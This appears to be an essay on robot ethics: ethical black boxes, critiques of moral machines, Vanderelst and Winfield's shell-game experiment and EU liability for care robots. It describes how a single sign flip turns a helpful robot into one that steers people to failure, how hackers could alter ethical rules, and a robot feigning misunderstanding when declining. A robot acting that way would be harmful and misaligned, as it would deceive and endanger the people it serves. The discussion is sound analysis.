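Some problems will appear only once robots are in use, and someone will have to investigate them. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry an ethical black box, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously record the robot's sensor readings, motor actions and software decisions, with the time of each. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots.

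Suppose a care robot rolls past a woman lying on the floor of her room. The manufacturer might say its camera could not have seen her, while her family suspects the robot ignored her. A recorder could show whether the robot detected a person, whether it classified her as needing help, and whether a planned rescue failed because a chair blocked the door. Each fault needs a different repair, and different people might be responsible.

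Winfield's consequence engine would be easy to record, because an investigator could see from the scores which harm had determined the outcome. A language model's decision is harder to reconstruct. The recorder would need to save the model's input images and instructions, its output, and its exact version, so that investigators could rerun the case. The model's written reasons would be useful evidence, but they might not match what produced its decision.

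A single camera recording at five megabits a second produces about 20 terabytes of video a year. A one-kilobyte text record every second would take up only about 32 gigabytes over the same period. A recorder could keep the text for a year and overwrite the video after a few days unless someone reported an incident before then.

The records that European law will require are much narrower than an ethical black box. They cover safety-related decisions by software safety systems, and the European Union allows their use only to show a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation. A separate log, kept for the same purpose, must cover five years of safety software versions and interventions in the machine. These provisions would not entitle the woman's daughter to see what the robot had recorded, and they might not cover a decision to help one resident before another if both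 choices were physically safe.

An ethical black box would also have to work in bedrooms and bathrooms. Residents might reasonably object to a machine that stores pictures of them getting dressed, even if only an accident investigator may see the pictures. A designer could let a resident turn off the video recording, or replace it with a rough outline of her position. If she then fell, the outline might show when she reached the floor but not what the robot had been holding.

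## Should robots be given ethical decisions at all?

A care home needs an ethical black box only if its robot makes choices that somebody may later want to question. Some researchers would prefer that robots did not make such choices. Winfield, who built one of the first ethical robots, now shares their doubts.

### More power, more ethics

Moor argues that as robots become more autonomous, they will have to act in situations where people could get hurt, so their makers will have to give them more ethical ability, "like it or not". Wallach and Allen reason in much the same way. Moor gives disaster relief as one example. He calls the human response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans dangerously incompetent, and thinks computers that can track large amounts of information might decide more competently and fairly whom to help first.

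Moor's conclusion does not follow for every machine. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) distinguishes between working in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Its example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on the warning, but the operator makes the decision. A computer that plans relief deliveries could likewise propose an order for an official to approve. Moor's argument therefore also needs the premise that the robot will sometimes have to act before a person can decide.

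Wallach also expects engineers to learn from building moral machines, because tests would show where a machine without emotions or consciousness falls short. Sharkey replies that developers have more reason to show a robot's strengths than to look for its limits. She adds that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for months to learn that this is a bad idea.

### Calmer than a soldier

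Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who are sometimes frightened or angry. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it could take risks that a soldier would not. It might have better sensors, combine information faster, and avoid the human habit of fitting new evidence to prior expectations. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin does not expect perfection, but he is convinced that robots can behave "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of".

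It is reasonable to compare robots with people as they are, and Waymo's crash figures are based on the same comparison. But most of Arkin's reasons concern human faults that a robot would lack, and a robot without those faults can still have poor judgement. For example, a calm robot might still mistake a farmer with a spade for a gunman.

Critics disagree about what robots lack. Bonnie Docherty, an opponent of autonomous weapons, points to compassion, which can stop a soldier from killing without good reason. The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that morality requires empathy, though he thinks it does require emotions. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected that robots lack common sense and do not understand the intentions behind people's actions. His objection is the hardest for Arkin to answer because it holds whether or not morality requires emotions.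 It also applies in care homes. A robot would never snap at a resident, as an exhausted nurse might, but that would not help it tell whether the resident was confused.

### Sharkey's case for keeping robots out

Sharkey's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision calls for moral competence when it has no single correct answer and depends on understanding the people involved.
2. Existing robots do not have this understanding, and there is little evidence that they soon will.
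3. People remain responsible for what robots do in the roles they are given.
4. People should therefore keep robots out of roles that call for such decisions.

She applies this to robots that kill and to robots that look after children or older people. Even a robot bartender would have to decide who has had enough to drink.

She also thinks that most "ethical" robots are misnamed. On her account, Winfield's e-puck addresses a safety problem, the Andersons' software handles patient reminders, and Arkin's governor is a military situation adviser. People who hear a robot called ethical may credit it with understanding and forget that its designers and owners are responsible for what it does.

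Sharkey's relabelling works well for an e-puck with one person to rescue, since everybody agrees that the walker should not fall into the hole. It works less well where there is no single correct answer, such as which of two people to save, or whether to challenge a patient's refusal, the question that most divided the Andersons' ethicists. "Patient reminders" fairly describes the software but not the decision, which calls for moral competence by Sharkey's own test. That strengthens her case against leaving the decision to such simple software.

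Her second premise has weakened since her 2017 paper. Language models can now often name the danger in a scene, which no robot could do then, but nobody has shown that they can reliably tell a considered refusal from a confused one. This gap is reason enough not to let a robot settle the matter alone, but it no longer supports a general claim that robots understand nothing about social situations.

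### Seven reasons and their replies

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons researchers usually give for building moral machines and reject all of them. In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan reply to their objections point by point. The table summarises the exchange.

| Reason for building moral machines | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
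| They are inevitable | A machine can work in a hospital without having a moral role | A car about to crash has no time to consult anyone |
| They would prevent harm | Guards, sensors and limits on use already do this | Safety features do not rescue people or choose between them |
| Complex robots are unpredictable | Restrict where they work | Restrictions can cost lives if the robot is safer than people |
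| The public would trust them | It is unclear whether people should trust the program, its designer or the process | People can trust all three, but moral reasoning may raise or lower that trust |
| They could refuse immoral requests | It is often unclear which requests are immoral | A simple machine cannot consider the circumstances at all |
| They would reason better than people | Nobody agrees on the standard, and people might lose their own moral skills | In an emergency people act on instinct, while a machine may have time to weigh the options |
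| They would teach us about ethics | People do not reason by ethical theories | MedEthEx produced a principle that nobody had stated before |

In the example given for the objection about immoral requests, a couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car. The car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this to show how hard it is to say what a moral machine should do. But the car applies a fixed safety rule and does no moral reasoning, so the example counts at least as much against the simple devices they prefer as against moral machines.

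A car that could reason about the woman's situation would still have to find out whether she was in danger, and any drunk driver could claim to be in danger. A better solution might be a button that starts the engine and alerts the police. She could then get away, and the police could judge her reasons afterwards.

Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster needs no ethics, but they think safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing would allow harm, when the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. A care robot could face all three in one morning, with a resident on the floor, two residents calling for help and another refusing her pills. Formosa and Ryan also require that handing the decision to a person be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Much of the disagreement is about how often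 this condition holds.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue. This is narrower than a ban on machine ethics, and many machine ethicists are also cautious about commercial use. Eight researchers replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), agreeing on little except that the research was valuable. Poulsen wanted care robots to adapt to each patient's values, but only in limited situations that people had set beforehand. He thought a surgical robot should probably not make ethical decisions, because changing its goals during an operation could injure the patient. Winfield, another of the eight, was sceptical of any use of robots that make ethical decisions outside the laboratory.

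### The shell game

Winfield's doubts grew out of an experiment. In 2014 a BBC presenter asked him whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. The answer was obviously yes, but Winfield wrote in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016) that he had not realised how easy it would be.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) based their test on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which. They replaced the cups with two large buttons on the floor, one earning a reward and the other a penalty. A red NAO robot stood in for the player and headed for a button without knowing which was correct. A blue NAO robot knew the answer and had an ethical layer like the one in their earlier experiments.

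The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either one. For each of these five actions, the layer used the same formula as before to score both robots by their predicted distance from the wrong button. A robot on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one on the correct button scored close to 1.

One line of code determined how the blue robot used these scores. In the table, *q_player* is the player's score and *q_robot* is the blue robot's.

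| Version | Maximises | If the player heads for the wrong button | If the player heads for the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q_player* | Points to the correct one, and the player switches | Does nothing |
| Competitive | *q_robot* | Takes the correct one itself | Gets there first and blocks the player |
| Aggressive | −*q_player* | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one, and the player switches |

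The helpful and aggressive versions differ by a minus sign. With the sign reversed, the player's success has a value of almost −1 and failure has a value of −0.08. The robot therefore steers the player towards failure, because its value is higher.

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result hardly surprising. They also did not test how easily a robot could fool a person, because they programmed the player to believe the blue robot's pointing. But the aggressive robot needed no new abilities, because it used the same predictions and knowledge of what was good for the player. Removing the force limit from a robot arm also makes it more dangerous, but the arm still has no way to work out what would hurt someone most.

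### Winfield's doubts

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still supported ethical robots, provided that laws prevented their misuse. They were more pessimistic in the published version of the paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). There they argue that an ethical robot has to know what is good and bad for people, that anyone who can change its rules can use this knowledge to harm them, and that engineers cannot reliably prevent such changes. They conclude that there are serious doubts about giving ethical decisions to robots whose mistakes could kill.

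Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways the rules could go wrong. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users, much as Volkswagen built its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Standards and the fear of exposure would discourage this, but no technical measure would stop it. A user or a support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, so Vanderelst and Winfield would prefer robots without adjustable ethics. They worry most about hackers, who could change the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

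Encryption would help, and so would having the robot check its rules against a secure server. If this check fails, the robot would shut down in the 2016 version of the paper and carry on without its ethical rules in the 2018 version. Neither is safe for a care robot, because a resident lying on the floor would get no help from a robot that had shut down, and perhaps none from one that had lost its rule about rescuing people.

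In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield recalls that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, and writes "Now I'm not so sure." He went a little further in a 2025 talk, which explained how to make an ethical robot "and why we probably shouldn't". Winfield described machine ethics as basic research and the ethics of the people who make and use robots as much more pressing. His recent work follows this priority, and Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) introduces him as a developer of standards for ethics and transparency.

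The hacking argument against ethical robots may also count against ordinary safety systems. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that hackers can attack ordinary driverless cars, but consider ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. A safety filter has the same weakness. Reversing the sign of *h* in a control barrier function would force a robot to approach people instead of keeping away from them, but nobody concludes from this that robots should not avoid collisions. Manufacturers instead lock the software and limit who can change it.

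Ethical rules are harder to lock, because a care robot is more useful if its staff can adapt it to each resident. A robot constitution is also ordinary text, so an attacker could reverse a rule by deleting the word "not". This supports Winfield's preference for fixed settings, but fixing them would give up the flexibility that made ethical rules attractive. Leaving the rules out would not remove the danger either, because a robot run by a language model already has a great deal of information about what hurts people.

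### When not deciding is also a choice

Sharkey's advice is easiest to follow with machines that do one job. Formosa and Ryan discuss Robbins's idea of envelopment, which means enclosing a machine's work so that nothing unexpected can reach it. A dishwasher can't hit anyone because it cleans plates inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink might. A care home could apply this idea with a locked pill dispenser and a hoist on a ceiling rail.

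General-purpose robots are useful because they are not enclosed, and Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that nobody can build a cage around a machine that makes up its plans on the spot. Suppose a care home buys such a robot only to carry laundry, and one night it passes a woman lying on the floor. If it carries on with the laundry, it leaves her there, so it faces an ethical decision even though it has no caring duties.

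Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give a more ordinary example, in which an older person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They doubt that anyone can say whether a good robot would fetch it. Formosa and Ryan answer that it usually should, because people do not normally override adults' choices for the sake of their health. Even a robot without ethical reasoning will either fetch the wine or not, and its designer will have made that decision, probably years earlier and without having met the person.

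Sharkey's advice therefore still works for roles, but not for every situation. A care home can refuse to leave a robot in charge at night, however capable it is, but it cannot ensure that a robot moving among residents never meets a moral problem. It can, however, have people decide beforehand what the robot should do in common cases. A robot needs no moral competence to follow the rule "If someone is on the floor, stop, call a nurse and stay with her", only the ability to recognise a person on the floor.

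This approach has greater drawbacks where staff are scarce. Poulsen argues that a worldwide shortage of caregivers will make robots with some ethical ability necessary. Sharkey's caution is easy to accept when the alternative to an imperfect robot is a good nurse, but when there is no nurse, the robot only has to be better than having nobody there. However, a manager could use the same argument to avoid hiring nurses, so it matters whether the home has really tried to find them.

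### Stop, ask or decline

A robot can stop, ask a person or decline the task instead of deciding alone or staying out of care altogether. Stopping does little harm when nothing is getting worse, as when a resident says she does not want the coffee after all, but it is a bad choice when she is slipping out of her chair.

A robot that asks before acting leaves the decision to a person, but someone has to answer its questions. Suppose a care home has 40 residents and its robots ask five questions a day about each of them. That is 200 questions a day, or about one every seven minutes around the clock. At two minutes each, answering them would take nearly seven hours, which is most of a nurse's shift. A tired nurse might start approving everything without reading it, and the robots would then in effect be making the decisions.

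The robots could ask less often by handling easy cases themselves, but they would have to recognise which cases were easy. The designer also has to decide what a robot does if nobody answers. If a resident wants to go out into the garden at night and the nurse is busy, the designer can put the resident's freedom first by having the robot unlock the door after a minute, or her safety first by having it keep the door locked. Setting a time limit can therefore be an ethical decision, even though it looks like a technical one.

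A driverless car may not have time to ask a human what to do. Ben Byford, another of the eight researchers, doubts that a passenger could take over quickly enough, and cites the view that expecting people to stay alert during the ride may be too optimistic. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, he suggests it may be safer never to hand control to the passenger at short notice.

Declining a task is honest and leaves the user free to look for help elsewhere. A healthy adult who is refused a fourth glass of wine can get it from the kitchen, but a resident who cannot stand has to do without, so the refusal interferes with her life much more. The robot should at least tell her that it is declining and offer to call someone. If it pretends not to have understood, she may keep repeating herself and never learn that she needs to ask a nurse.

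### Who answers for the robot?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson compares computers that make decisions to landmines. A landmine's makers and users are still responsible although they are far away when someone steps on it, and she thinks they would remain responsible even if the mine could assess its surroundings before exploding. The Andersons agree that people should be held responsible, and would blame the robot's designers and builders.

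It is hard to say which people are responsible when a robot injures someone. Barez asks whether the injured person should blame the user who gave the command, the company that built the robot's body or the firm that trained the model. In June 2026, he noted that nobody had yet tested product liability and consumer law in such cases.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive partly answers this question by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2026) reports that member states must adapt their laws by 9 December 2026, that the directive covers AI and other software, and that victims can claim for psychological harm. Suppliers of AI systems can therefore be liable in the same way as makers of physical goods, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The directive applies only to products that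 reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover injuries caused by older robots.

Suppose a new robot in a care home serves a resident scalding coffee and she burns her lap. She could claim against the robot's manufacturer, and perhaps against the supplier of the model, without proving that either was careless. The nurse who said "Take her the coffee" gave an ordinary instruction and bears little responsibility. The care home would bear more if it had ignored the manufacturer's warnings or left the robot alone with residents it was not meant to serve.

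The directive is also relevant to Winfield's worry about hackers. The law firm Reed Smith explains that failing to provide security updates can count as a defect, and that companies cannot use contracts to exclude their liability for software. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to protect a robot's rules for as long as people use it, and could not escape a claim by calling the robot an ethical agent, though the public might still blame the robot.

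The law is less clear about a robot that works as its designer intended. Suppose it goes to the woman with the burnt wrist, and the man across the corridor slides out of his chair and breaks his hip. To get compensation under the directive, he would have to show that the robot was defective, although any choice would have left somebody waiting. Formosa and Ryan suggest that regulation can address such cases, and mention a proposal that all users of driverless cars pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risks they impose on others. A similar fund for care robots could pay for the man's treatment without a dispute about defects. The question of blame would remain, and he might reasonably look first to the manager who decided how many nurses to have on duty that night.
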